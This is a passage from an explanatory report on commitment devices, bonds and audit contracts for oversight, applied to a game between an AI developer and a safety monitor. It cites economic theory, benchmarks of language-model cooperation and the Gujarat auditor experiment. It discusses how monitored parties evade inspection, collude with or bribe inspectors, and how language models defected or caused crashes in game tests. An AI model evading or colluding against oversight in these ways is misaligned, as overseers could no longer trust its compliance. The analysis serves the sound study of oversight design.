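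In one such example, each player picks a number from 0 to 2. Without commitment, player 1 picks about 0.98 and player 2 about 0.18, and their payoffs are 1.33 and −19.52. Player 2 strongly prefers player 1's number to be low. If only player 2 could commit, it would pick a number that led player 1 to choose 0, leaving player 1 with a payoff of 0. Player 1 therefore rules out every number below 8/9. With this restriction, player 2's best commitment is 1/9, player 1 picks 8/9, and both do better than without commitment, with payoffs of 1.78 and −17.79. *Bilateral commitment* (2009), the published version of the paper, concludes that in some games both players can do better than in every Nash equilibrium.

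Renou (2009), in *Commitment games*, works out which payoffs are possible when players can commit to a subset of their strategies before play. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, such commitments do not produce cooperation, because if one player rules out defection, the other can exploit it by defecting. Renou finds that commitment can lead to efficient outcomes when the players repeat the game a fixed number of times. A strategy is then a plan for all the rounds, so a player can commit to using only plans that answer cooperation with cooperation.

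The choice of which commitments to permit can do harm. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2024) studies a leader that can commit only to certain sets of actions. In their example, a firm must commit either to producing between 1/8 and 1/3 of a unit or to staying outside that range. Without commitment, it would produce 5/11 and, by their formula, earn about 0.124. If it commits to staying outside the range, it can still produce 5/11, but there is also a second equilibrium in which it produces 1/8 and earns 0.024. If the firm expects that second equilibrium, it commits to the range instead, produces 1/3 and earns 0.081. If it could decline to commit, it would be sure of earning 0.124.

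### Promises that depend on the other side's promise

With the bond, the monitor should promise few inspections only if the developer has bound itself. A conditional promise lets the monitor do this, but two conditional promises can contradict each other. Suppose two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices keeps both promises. If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma promise to match each other's action, they could both cooperate or both defect, and the promises do not determine which. If one promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, they cannot both keep their promises.

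Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) avoid the circle in *A commitment folk theorem* by making each promise depend on the other player's promise instead of the other player's action. Each player picks a device, a rule that assigns one action to every device the other player might pick, so once both have picked, each rule gives exactly one action. A shop's advertisement would have to set a price for every advertisement the other shop might place. A newspaper could therefore reject the $50 promise because it sets no price against an identical advertisement.

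Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a divorce in which each spouse can cooperate or be aggressive, with the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each may hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible lawyer, who cooperates with other flexible lawyers and is aggressive towards everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, so both spouses can hire one and cooperate, even though they play only once.

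The devices are voluntary. Either spouse can do without a lawyer and choose an action directly, and the other spouse's lawyer cannot react to that choice. Similarly, in the monitoring game, a developer can refuse to sign anything and still decide in private whether to comply.

### What conditional devices can sustain

Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a rich enough set of devices, voluntary commitments can support almost any agreement between two players. The agreement must give each player at least its minmax payoff, the lowest payoff the other player can force on it when it plays its best response. Economists call such results folk theorems, after a similar result for repeated games.

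In the running game, the monitor can hurt the developer most by inspecting every time, in which case the developer complies and gets −1. The developer can hurt the monitor most by violating every time, in which case the monitor inspects and gets −4. Devices can therefore sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives the developer at least −1 and the monitor at least −4.

Compliance without inspections, which gives both players 0, meets this test easily. But so does an agreement under which the developer violates in 40 per cent of releases and the monitor never inspects. The developer's average payoff is then 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, and the monitor's is 0.4 × (−10) = −4. Without any commitments, the monitor would get −10/7, which is far better.

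The proof shows how the players could reach this outcome without an outside referee. Each player simultaneously submits a plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both submit the same plan, they add their numbers and drop the whole-number part, so 0.7 and 0.5 add to 1.2 and give a result of 0.2. Under the plan above, a result below 0.4 leads to an uninspected violation, and any other result leads to uninspected compliance. If either player picks its number at random, every result is equally likely, so the other player cannot influence the result.

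If the plans differ, the monitor falls back on inspecting and the developer falls back on violating, so neither gains by rejecting the plan. A monitor that rejected it would face a certain violation and get −4 at best, which is no more than the plan gives it. A developer that rejected it would face a certain inspection and get −1 at best instead of 1.6.

The weak point is the developer's threat to violate if the monitor refuses the plan and inspects. Carrying out the threat would give the developer −6, while complying would give it −1. The developer would therefore need to be bound to the threat, and a court is unlikely to enforce a promise to break a safety rule. Without the threat, a monitor that refuses the plan returns to the game without commitment and gets −10/7, so it would reject any plan with uninspected violations in more than one release in seven. A monitor that could commit on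 its own would get −4/9 by refusing, so it would reject any plan with uninspected violations in more than about 4 per cent of releases.

The results therefore depend heavily on who designs the devices. A developer that drafted the contracts could include the threat and offer only the plan that gives it 1.6. A legislature could exclude contracts that permit or threaten violations. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether an outside body or the players would create the devices, but they suggest a designer might want to offer only those that lead to efficient or fair outcomes.

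Even good commitment devices leave the players with a coordination problem. Kalai and colleagues compare them to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They expect the two would usually manage this if they could talk first, even if nothing they said was binding. A developer and a monitor can also negotiate, but they will disagree about which contract to sign.

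### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a version of conditional commitment for computer programs, which he called program equilibrium. As Kalai and colleagues describe it, each player submits a program that reads the other program's code and then determines its player's action, possibly with some randomness. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

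In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program might cooperate if the other program's text is identical to its own and defect otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and a player that changes its program to defect loses the other's cooperation. Kalai and colleagues point out that programs that try to work out each other's behaviour may never finish. Comparing texts avoids this problem, but even a harmless difference in wording would end the cooperation.

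Tennenholtz's programs randomise separately, which limits the payoffs players can reach. In one game that Kalai and colleagues describe, a player wins 10 by fighting when the other gives way. If both fight, they get 2 each, and if both give way, they get nothing. If a shared random draw decides who gives way, each player can average 5. With separate draws, they sometimes both fight or both give way, and the most they can average while earning equal amounts is 3.125 each.

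The limit does not protect the monitor in the running game. The players can reach the payoffs of 1.6 and −4 without a shared draw if the monitor's program never inspects and the developer's violates 40 per cent of the time. A player who can read the other side's code can see what it promises, but the promise may still be bad for that player.

### When two-sided commitment lowers welfare

The folk theorem shows that commitment devices can support bad outcomes as well as good ones. In some games, letting both sides make binding promises creates an equilibrium with a lower total payoff than anything possible without them. Geffner (2026), in *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, gives an example in which a sender knows a fact and advises a receiver, who then acts. The sender could be a shopkeeper who knows whether a product is defective. A developer reporting to a regulator on the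 safety of its own model is in a similar position.

Before the sender learns the fact, both players can promise payments that depend on the fact and on what the receiver does. Each payment can go to the other player or to nobody, which is called "burning" money. Like the developer's bond, a promise to burn money costs nothing unless the specified outcome occurs.

In Geffner's example, the fact is L or R with equal probability, and the receiver chooses action 0 or 1. The sender's payoff is listed first.

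| | Action 0 | Action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **L** | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **R** | 4, 0 | 0, 2 |

Without promises, the receiver always takes action 0, because the sender wants action 0 in both cases and its advice is worthless. The sender gets 4 and the receiver averages 2, for a total of 6.

Now suppose the sender promises to burn 5, and the receiver promises to burn 12, if the receiver takes action 0 when the fact is R. The sender then wants action 1 when the fact is R, so it gives honest advice and the receiver follows it. Neither burns any money, but the sender's average payoff falls to 2 and the receiver's rises to 3, for a total of 5.

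The sender has lost half its payoff, but it would get 0 if it withdrew its promise. The receiver's promise would still stand, and the receiver, no longer trusting the advice, would always take action 1 to avoid burning 12. The receiver keeps its promise because both players expect the advice to become worthless if that promise changes, which would leave the receiver with 2 instead of 3. A better equilibrium with a total of 6 still exists, so simultaneous promises can lead to this loss but don't guarantee it.

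Geffner also shows that the order of the promises matters.

| Who commits first | Lowest total payoff in equilibrium | Is there always an efficient equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once | Can be lower than without promises | No |
| Sender | The best total from always taking the same action | No |
| Receiver | Can be lower than without promises | Yes |

If the informed player commits first, the players' total payoff is at least what the best fixed action would give them, but they may not use the information well. If the uninformed player commits first, an efficient equilibrium always exists, but a bad one may exist too. No order guarantees both the minimum total payoff and the existence of an efficient equilibrium.

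These results rely on the generous assumptions that the promised payments have no upper limit and that someone can verify the fact afterwards. They also measure welfare by adding the two players' payoffs, which is reasonable for money but not for the arbitrary units of the running game. The warning still applies to bonds, because a penalty that nobody pays can move the players to an outcome that one of them likes much less.

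### Experiments with learning agents and language models

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents can learn to use commitments. They objected that conditional devices require players to reveal their strategies or even their source code. In their system, each agent reveals only the action it proposes to take next. After seeing all the proposals, each agent decides whether to commit to them. If every agent commits, the system carries out the proposals. Otherwise, each agent acts freely.

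In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it. When they had no joint commitment, their probability of cooperating fell to zero, so the commitment explains their cooperation. Each agent also learned to reject a plan under which it would cooperate while the other defected. Agents that trained independently without commitments ended up defecting, as did agents that could offer each other payments. Each result is an average over ten training runs.

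In another game, no single-round agreement could benefit both agents, because one could gain only at the other's expense. When the agents could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns making the sacrifice, and both gained overall. In a separate test, agents who could contribute to a common fund agreed on a joint plan more than 99 per cent of the time, in groups of two, three, five and ten.

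The agents could not break a commitment because the system carried it out for them. The experiment therefore shows that self-interested agents can learn which commitments are worth making, but not whether they would keep them.

Language models behave less predictably when a prompt only describes a commitment. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 scenarios based on known AI risks, such as two rival states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each is structured as a simple two-player game. In the main tests, each model played against a copy of itself, and the 15 models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 61 per cent of the time.

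The researchers then tested five remedies on six of the models by adding text to the scenarios, in four wordings. A binding contract raised the share of best outcomes by only 3 percentage points from a baseline of 62 per cent. A trusted mediator that privately recommended an action to each player raised it by 31 points, the largest gain. The mediator may have done so well partly because it told each model what to do.

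Contracts did the most harm in Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other. Each would rather go straight while the other swerves, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. Crashes rose from 6 per cent of cases to 38 per cent with contracts and 26 per cent with non-binding messages. Cobben and colleagues explain that models often went straight when told that the other driver would swerve. Similar reassurances could strengthen both players' temptations in the monitoring game.

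In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) obtained much better results with contracts. They matched six language models with each other in every combination, in four games where individual and collective interests conflict. Without help, the models consistently defected. Of the four remedies tested, contracts and mediators were the most effective, ahead of repeated play and reputation. The remedies worked even better in a simulation where models that earned more became more common.

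Part of the difference is probably due to what the researchers meant by a contract. In *CoopEval*, a contract set payments between the players that could make cooperation the better choice for a selfish player. In the other benchmark, a contract was a passage in a story, and the model had to decide how seriously to take it. The mediators differed too. Tewolde and colleagues let a player hand over its decision to a mediator, which then acted according to who else had done so. The mediator's rules were public, which makes it similar to the conditional devices of Kalai and colleagues. The models' starting points also differed, and models that always defect have more room to improve.

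None of these three experiments had one model inspect another. Cobben and colleagues used only games in which both players have the same role, and argue that a regulator and a firm face the same underlying dilemma as the players in a game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. That does not hold in the running game, because a developer's best choice depends on whether an inspection is coming, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma defecting is best whatever the other player does. The solver and auditor that Agarwal and colleagues trained did have the unequal roles of developer and inspector, but neither could offer the other a commitment. A direct test would let one model post a bond and an auditor model commit to an inspection rate, then check whether the auditor keeps inspecting after the violations stop.

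## Audit contracts: when the promise to inspect is not believed

In tax collection and lending, the monitored party reports its income or profit before the other side decides whether to check. The developer in the running game sends no report, but real developers do, for example when they publish safety test results. Economists use contract theory, the study of agreements between people who know different things, to work out what the monitor should promise to do after each possible report. The best contracts in this theory rely on a promise that the monitor will later want to break.

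### Paying to learn the truth

In 1979 the economist Robert Townsend studied an investor who funds a project whose income only the entrepreneur can see. Economists call this costly state verification because the investor can find out the true income only at a cost. Before anyone knows the income, the contract fixes which income reports the investor will verify and what the entrepreneur pays after each.

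Ahmadzadeh (2026) explains in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* that Townsend's best contract resembles a debt. Every report that the investor doesn't verify must require the same payment, because otherwise the entrepreneur would always choose whichever of those reports required the smallest one. The entrepreneur therefore pays a fixed sum when his income is high enough. When he reports that he can't pay it, the investor checks the books, much as creditors do in a bankruptcy.

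Townsend's investor always verifies some reports and never verifies others. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 that it is usually better to audit some reports at random and reward people whose reports turn out to be true. Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, had reached similar results for people who care only about their average income. The title comes from a Kurosawa film in which brigands demand tribute from a village without knowing what it owns, and plundering it to find out takes effort.

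In their model, a taxpayer with income x sends a report. Report i carries a tax tᵢ and a probability pᵢ of an audit. After an audit that confirms the report, the taxpayer pays fᵢ in place of the tax. After an audit that exposes a lie, the taxpayer loses everything. Someone whose true income is xᵢ reports it honestly if

(1 − pᵢ)(xᵢ − tᵢ) + pᵢ(xᵢ − fᵢ) ≥ (1 − pⱼ)(xᵢ − tⱼ)

for every false report j whose tax the person could afford. The left side is what an honest taxpayer keeps on average, and the right side is what a liar keeps. The right side has no term for an audit because a liar who meets one keeps nothing.

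### A small tax example

Suppose half of all taxpayers earn 100 and owe 40, while the other half earn 40 and owe 10. An audit costs the tax office 12. Nobody gains by overstating an income, so the office needs to audit only low reports. A high earner keeps 60 by reporting honestly. By reporting 40, the same person keeps 90 without an audit and nothing with one:

60 ≥ 90(1 − p), which gives p ≥ 1/3

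| What the office does with low reports | Share audited | Net revenue per taxpayer |
|---|---|---|
| Never audits | 0 | 10 |
| Always audits | 1 | 19 |
| Audits at random | 1/3 | 23 |
| Audits at random and refunds honest taxpayers | 0.3 | 23.2 |

In the last row, low earners pay about 14.3 in advance and get all of it back if an audit confirms their report, so they still pay 10 on average. The refund helps because liars also pay the higher sum in advance but never get it back.

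Larger rewards would reduce audits further. If the office added a bonus of 900 to the refund, it could cut the audit rate to 3 per cent. No contract of this kind is best, because a larger bonus would always save a little more. Border and Sobel point out that taxpayers would eventually stop believing such offers, so they assume that the office never pays out more than it took. In their efficient contracts under that limit, the office audits low reports more often than high ones, never audits the highest, and leaves honest taxpayers at least as well off after an audit.

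A refund could also help in the running game, where an inspection lowers a compliant developer's payoff by 1. A refund of 1 after each clean inspection would offset this loss, and the monitor could then deter violations by inspecting 40 per cent of the time instead of about 44 per cent (4/9).

### Why the office stops auditing

Everyone reports honestly under these contracts, so the office knows a person who declares 40 earns 40. An audit would cost 12 and reveal nothing, and under the last contract the office would also have to refund the tax. Border and Sobel acknowledge both reasons for skipping the audit, but they assume the office can commit and do not explain how.

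Without that assumption, the promise fails on most of the four questions from the first section. The office promises to audit one low report in three, but each taxpayer sees only whether they were audited. The office loses nothing by auditing less, and it can release itself from the promise at any time. A high earner who foresees this reports 40.

Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, credit the general result to Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde, who showed in 1985 that full compliance is impossible in a one-off game without commitment. Some high earners then lie and the office audits at random, as in the running game. If taxes are unchanged, the office still audits one in three low reports.

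The amount of lying depends on what the office gains from catching a liar. If it keeps the liar's whole income, it collects 90 more than the liar has already paid. An audit then pays for itself when about 13 per cent of low reports (12/90) are false, which happens when about 15 per cent of high earners lie. Net revenue is about 22.7, slightly below the 23 the office gets with commitment. But if the office receives only the unpaid tax of 30 and the rest of the penalty goes elsewhere, 40 per cent of low reports (12/30) must be false before an audit pays for itself. Two-thirds of high earners then lie and net revenue falls to 15, so commitment is worth much more to an office that does not keep the penalties.

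In *Auditing Without Commitment*, Khalil (1997) lets the principal (the side that offers the contract) change the contract's other terms too. The principal buys goods from a firm that may have high or low costs, and only the firm knows which. Since the principal can't commit to auditing, it needs a reason to audit, so the contract has to tolerate some false claims about costs. Khalil finds that the principal audits more often than it would if it could commit. A low-cost firm makes no extra profit from its private knowledge, and a high-cost firm produces more than it would if everyone knew its costs. The principal probably accepts this wasteful extra production because a larger order raises what it recovers from a false claim, so fewer false claims are enough to justify an audit.

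### Giving the audits to someone else

One remedy is to hand the decision to someone who is not tempted to stop inspecting. *Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989) studies a government that can make binding promises only about public totals, because outsiders cannot check how it divides its audit budget among taxpayers. The government does worse than it would with full commitment if it promises those totals and controls the audits itself, but it can do as well if it hands control to a manager whose pay depends on the same totals. This works even though the public learns no more than before, because the manager chooses whom to audit based on that pay rather than on the government's interests.

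In the running game, a legislature could pay an inspection agency 1.1 for each visit that a random draw requires and nothing for any other visit. If a visit costs the agency 1, it earns 0.1 by going, even when it expects to find nothing. This solves the problem only if the legislature keeps paying. After years of clean reports, the legislature is tempted to stop paying for inspections, just as the monitor was tempted to stop carrying them out, and it can cut a budget more easily than it can cancel a contract.

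Paying for violations found is less effective. Suppose the monitor received a bounty b for each violation it caught. Without commitment, the violation rate would be 1/(7 + b), so a bounty of 7 would halve it from 1/7 to 1/14. No bounty could reduce it to zero, because the monitor would collect nothing if there were no violations to find. Using Italian tax data, the economist Edoardo Di Porto and his co-authors compared the choices of auditors who gain from the evasion they uncover with a policy to which the tax authority had committed. They used the difference to estimate how much was lost by leaving the choice to the auditors.

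Delegation can also make promises to the monitored party more believable. *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship* (Strausz, 1997) models a principal who can monitor a worker directly or hire a supervisor with the same monitoring technology. Nobody can commit to monitoring, and only the person who monitors sees the result. Strausz finds that hiring the supervisor is profitable because the principal can then control incentives better and commit to a wider range of wages. For instance, a principal who monitors alone might deny having seen good work to avoid paying a bonus, while a supervisor who does not pay the bonus has no such motive.

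Another possibility is to prevent the principal from learning too much. *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017) adds a mediator who receives the agent's report and then picks a contract partly at random. The principal sees the contract but not the report, so it can remain uncertain enough to find an audit worthwhile. A developer would then send its safety report to an intermediary instead of the monitor. That would be hard to reconcile with publishing the report, which also serves people other than the monitor.

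### Making inspection worthwhile afterwards

Ahmadzadeh studies a regulator that can set rules but can't use fines or payments. The regulator limits each firm's pollution, but without an inspection, only the firm knows how strict a limit it can meet. If the limit is too strict, the firm closes or moves away, and both sides get nothing.

A regulator that could fully commit to its promises would inspect some firms at random and reward honest ones with a laxer limit. Firms would find the promised reward hard to believe, because once the regulator knows what a firm can achieve, it would rather impose the stricter limit.

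Suppose instead that the regulator can commit to its limits but not to inspections, which it decides on later. A firm can either accept a common limit without an inspection or claim that it needs a laxer one. For firms that claim this, the regulator sets a fallback limit that applies unless it inspects, and that is so strict that every firm would reject it. The regulator then chooses to inspect, because inspecting lets it set a limit the firm can meet, while skipping the inspection would lose it all the benefits of the firm's production.

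This does as well as the best policy under which a regulator either always or never inspects after a given report. If that policy involves inspecting some firms, a regulator that can fully commit does better still, because it can combine random inspections with rewards, which costs less.

Ahmadzadeh then considers the reverse case, in which the regulator can commit to inspections but not to limits. This is enough to match the previous result if inspecting even the least efficient firm is worth its cost, and the regulator only needs to promise to inspect any firm that asks. If inspecting the least efficient firms is not worthwhile, committing to inspections alone may be worse. The regulator then has to inspect some firms that it would rather exclude, because otherwise it would be tempted to relax the common limit to keep them.

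Ahmadzadeh gives a real example of each kind of partial commitment. Under the Clean Air Act, federal law fixes emission standards, but the US Environmental Protection Agency cannot guarantee how often it will inspect because Congress sets its budget each year. In the first phase of the EU's carbon market, from 2005 to 2007, the law required accredited outside auditors to verify emissions. But governments did not hold to a strict overall cap, and they handed out so many free allowances that the carbon price fell almost to zero, so the policy could be ineffective even if the auditors did their work properly.

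A comparable rule for AI would forbid the full release of a powerful model until it had been inspected, but allow a restricted release without an inspection. If the regulator gained 3 from a safe full release and lost 1 by inspecting, it would get 2 by inspecting and 0 by leaving the full release blocked. The rule works only if the regulator loses something when a useful product stays off the market. An agency held responsible only for accidents could ignore every application. The rule also has to withstand pressure to waive it, because a developer with a safe model and a regulator short of inspectors would both gain from a release without an inspection.

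### Repeated dealings

A monitor that expects to deal with the same developer again has another reason to keep inspecting. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024), the published version of Wagner and Knoepfle's paper, begins with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people. To save money, the American aviation regulator had increasingly trusted manufacturers to certify their own planes, and by 2018 Boeing certified nearly all of its own work.

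In this model, a firm's compliance depends partly on its effort and partly on luck, and a breach lasts for some time. The regulator cannot commit to anything. In the regulator's best equilibrium, the firm always makes full effort and reports every breach. While the firm reports that it is compliant, the regulator inspects at regular, predictable intervals, even though it already knows the firm is compliant. While the firm reports a breach, it pays fines and is not inspected. The fine is lower for early disclosure, because otherwise the firm might hide a breach and hope to fix it before the next inspection.

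The regulator keeps its schedule because the firm would notice a missed visit, conclude that nobody was watching and stop making an effort. Random visits would cost less if the regulator could commit to them. Without commitment they lose this advantage, because the firm cannot tell whether the regulator skipped a visit or the random draw did not call for one.

Repeating the running game shows the difference. A violation in this game leaves no trace for a later inspection to find, so a monitor that inspects predictably would have to inspect every release, for a payoff of −1 each time. Skipping an inspection raises its payoff by 1 for that release. Suppose, though, that the developer then stops trusting the monitor and both return to the equilibrium without commitment. The monitor's payoff from then on is −10/7 per release instead of −1. It therefore keeps inspecting if it values the next release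 at least 70 per cent as much as the current one.

If the developer could see each random draw after making its choice, the monitor could inspect just over 4/9 of releases and get a payoff of about −4/9. The developer would then notice any skipped inspection, and the monitor would have more to lose by returning to a payoff of −10/7. The monitor would keep its word as long as it valued the next release at least about half as much as the current one. Achim and Knoepfle suggest achieving a similar effect by having one body plan the inspections and another carry them out, with records that anyone can check.

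Predictable inspections work better when violations last. As violations become shorter in Achim and Knoepfle's model, the cost of using predictable inspections to enforce compliance grows without limit, while the cost of using random ones falls. A scheduled audit can catch a developer that never wrote its safety documentation, because the documentation will still be missing next month, but a developer that briefly turns off a safeguard can turn it back on before the auditors arrive.

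The developer also needs a reason to value the relationship. *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2025) removes the fines, so the principal can only approve or refuse resources, as a foreign-aid donor does. Trust and oversight then move in cycles. After each inspection the principal stops checking for a while, and a highly trusted agent stops making an effort. Cheaper inspections can make things worse, because excessive oversight reduces what the agent gets from the relationship and so weakens its reason to make an effort. In the running game, cheaper inspections always reduced violations, but the developer in that game could not choose to let the relationship decline.

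### Side deals between monitor and developer

When a principal delegates inspection to a supervisor, the worker being inspected may bribe the supervisor. Jean Tirole analysed this problem in 1986. He assumed that the supervisor, who may learn something about the worker, could hide evidence but not invent it. The worker will pay the supervisor to hide damaging evidence whenever the bribe costs less than exposure. The principal can prevent this by paying the supervisor at least as much for reporting the evidence as the worker would pay to suppress it.

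Such a side deal is called collusion, and a bond makes it more tempting. Suppose an inspector in the running game finds a violation and agrees to hide it. The developer keeps the 4 it gained and loses 1 to the visit, which leaves it with 3 instead of the −6 it would get if exposed, so it would pay up to 9 for the inspector's silence. With a bond of 31, exposure would leave it with −37, so it would pay up to 40.

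If the developer and the inspector split that 40 equally, the developer ends up with −17 after an inspection, the same as if it had posted a bond of only 11 and faced an honest inspector. Deterring a violation would then take a 20 per cent inspection rate, instead of the 10 per cent that is enough with a bond of 31 and an honest inspector.

Khalil and Lawarree (2006), in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, show that when the principal cannot commit to auditing, an auditor whose independence is fairly easy to compromise can be useless, and even very stiff penalties for fraud won't make auditing worthwhile. They therefore argue for independent external auditors. Where collusion is harder, *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship* (1997) concludes that it limits the wages to which a principal can commit, but that hiring a supervisor remains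 profitable because it still improves incentives.

*Restricted competition as a reward for public service. The case of auditors* (1989) proposes a way to make side deals less attractive without offering a bounty for every violation. The government would let auditors earn unusually high profits and revoke the licence of any auditor it catches helping with tax evasion. Taxpayers can then remain honest even if few are audited. The profits have to be large if cover-ups rarely come to light. To deter an auditor who is offered a bribe of 40 and has a one-in-ten chance of exposure, the licence would have to be worth about 400.

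Felli and Hortala-Vallve suggest rewarding a party that walks out of a side deal and reports what it learned during the negotiations. A developer that knows this has good reason not to propose a side deal. Angelucci and Russo (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information*, study cases where no outsider can verify the information and the supervisor and agent can strike side deals at any stage. They find that a supervisor is useful only if the principal appoints one before the agent acts. By that logic, an evaluator should be in place before the developer decides which tests to run.

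### Changing the contract later

Renegotiation can undo a commitment even when both sides are honest. Drew Fudenberg and Tirole examined this in 1990 with a worker who dislikes risk and whose pay depends on results, which gives the worker a reason to make an effort. Once the work is finished but before the results are known, the uncertain pay can no longer affect effort and only exposes the worker to risk. Both sides then gain by switching to fixed pay, since the worker will accept a little less on average to avoid the risk. But a worker who expects the switch has no reason to make the effort. In their equilibrium, the worker makes a high effort only some of the time, much as the developer sometimes violates in the game without commitment.

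The developer's bond has the same weakness between the release of a model and the inspection. In the previous section's example of a bond of 34.4 with false alarms, a compliant developer expects to lose 0.44 from the inspection and the monitor expects to lose 0.1, so both would prefer to cancel it and return the bond. A developer that had violated would gain about 4.44 from the same cancellation, ten times as much as a compliant one, and the monitor can't tell which kind of developer is asking for it.

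The contract should therefore fix the date and conditions for returning the bond. If exceptions are needed, for instance because a developer abandons a release, someone who represents the people at risk from a violation could decide on them.

### Who should hold the bond

The monitor is the obvious party to hold the bond because it finds the violations. Letting it keep forfeited bonds would reduce violations but also reward false accusations. The table shows both effects for a bond of 31 when the monitor has not committed to inspecting.

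| Who receives a forfeited bond | Violation rate | Monitor's gain from a successful false accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else | 1/7 | 0 |
| Half to the monitor | 2/45 | 15.5 |
| The monitor | 1/38 | 31 |

The violation rates assume that the monitor accuses only the guilty. For lying to be unprofitable, a monitor that keeps the whole bond must lose at least 31 each time it is caught if appeals expose half of all false accusations, and at least 279 if they expose one in ten.

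False accusations also destroy the bond's deterrent effect. If the monitor took the bond after every inspection, an inspected developer would lose it whether or not it had complied. The monitor would have to go back to inspecting 4/9 of releases. A compliant developer would get about −14.2 on average, so no developer would willingly post a bond on these terms.

A safer arrangement separates the tasks. An independent holder keeps the money for a fixed fee, the monitor presents its evidence, and a third body decides whether the developer has broken the rule. A forfeited bond goes to none of them, though it could pay for harm caused by violations. The monitor then loses its extra reason to inspect, so it needs another, such as the payment per required visit described above. The monitor and the developer could still collude, but the monitor could no longer profit by inventing a violation.

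Inspectors can still make honest mistakes. Let e be the share of inspections that wrongly cost a compliant developer its bond. The bond must then be 1/(1 − e) times as large as with perfect inspections. The table gives the average payoff of a developer that always complies and posts the smallest bond that works.

| False-alarm rate | No bond, 4/9 inspected | 10% inspected | 1% inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
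| 0 | −0.44 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| 5% | −0.44 | −0.26 | −0.22 |
| 10% | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.44 |
| 20% | −0.44 | −0.88 | −0.99 |

An honest developer gains from posting a larger bond in return for fewer inspections only if the false-alarm rate is below 10 per cent. At higher rates, it expects to lose more through false alarms than it saves on inspections. A developer that refuses a large bond may therefore be honest but doubt the quality of the tests.

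Better evidence can change the developer's mind. If one inspection in five gives a false alarm, a compliant developer loses 0.88 on average at a 10 per cent inspection rate. Suppose an independent second review confirms every real violation but clears four out of five developers accused by mistake. The false-alarm rate then falls to 4 per cent and the developer's average loss to about 0.23, roughly half what it would lose without a bond.

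## A field experiment that bound auditors in advance: factories in Gujarat

The remedies in the previous section rest mostly on theory. From 2009 to 2011, four economists tested several of them on working auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the economists and the state's environmental regulator changed who chose the auditors of polluting factories, who paid them and who checked their work. The auditors then filed far fewer false reports, and the dirtiest factories cut their pollution.

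### When factories chose their own auditors

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits the factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the factory and the regulator.

Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more work. This incentive existed even though the written rules looked strict. The regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report and shut a factory that filed no report, and no audit firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

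Factories that stayed in the old system paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues infer from the low prices that auditors often skipped some of the measurements. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it reviewed them mostly as a formality. This was collusion of the kind described in the previous section, except that the ordinary fee took the place of a secret bribe.

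### The four changes

The sample was all 473 factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to submit this type of audit. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts.

| Change | How it worked | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers drew an auditor for each factory, which had to use it | The factory |
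| Fixed pay | A central pool paid 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever the result | The factory |
| Repeat measurements | Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again | The auditor |
| Pay for accuracy (second year only) | The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000 | The auditor |

In the terms of the first section, the factory faced a hard device because it could no longer pick a lenient auditor, dismiss a strict one or make the fee depend on the result, though it could still offer a bribe. The auditor faced a soft device because it could still write a false report but might now lose money by doing so. The higher fee also gave it more to lose if the regulator struck it off.

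Auditors knew that colleges would repeat one reading in five, but not which ones. The colleges arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the audit. They were certified for a different class of factory, so none of the factories they visited could become their clients.

Neither the factories nor the auditors could release anyone from these arrangements, because the researchers made the draws and had raised the money themselves. Because the arrangements depended on the researchers, the commitment lasted only for the two years of the study. The researchers set no penalty for inaccurate readings in the first year, although an auditor might have expected to lose its place in the scheme for them.

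### How much more honest the auditors became

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured a sample of factories in the old system, without warning the auditors. This made it possible to compare reported and true pollution in both groups.

Auditors in the old system reported that 93 per cent of factories were within the legal limit for dust in chimney gases, but in the second measurements 59 per cent were over it. The false figures clustered just below the limit, where a reading attracts less attention than a very low one. Auditors put 73 per cent of factories between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the colleges found only 19 per cent in that range.

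Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in the audits than in the second measurements. The new system cut this gap by 23 points, or about four-fifths. The table gives the main estimates, with 95 per cent ranges calculated from the published standard errors. Pollution is given in standard deviations, which reflect how widely the readings for each pollutant vary.

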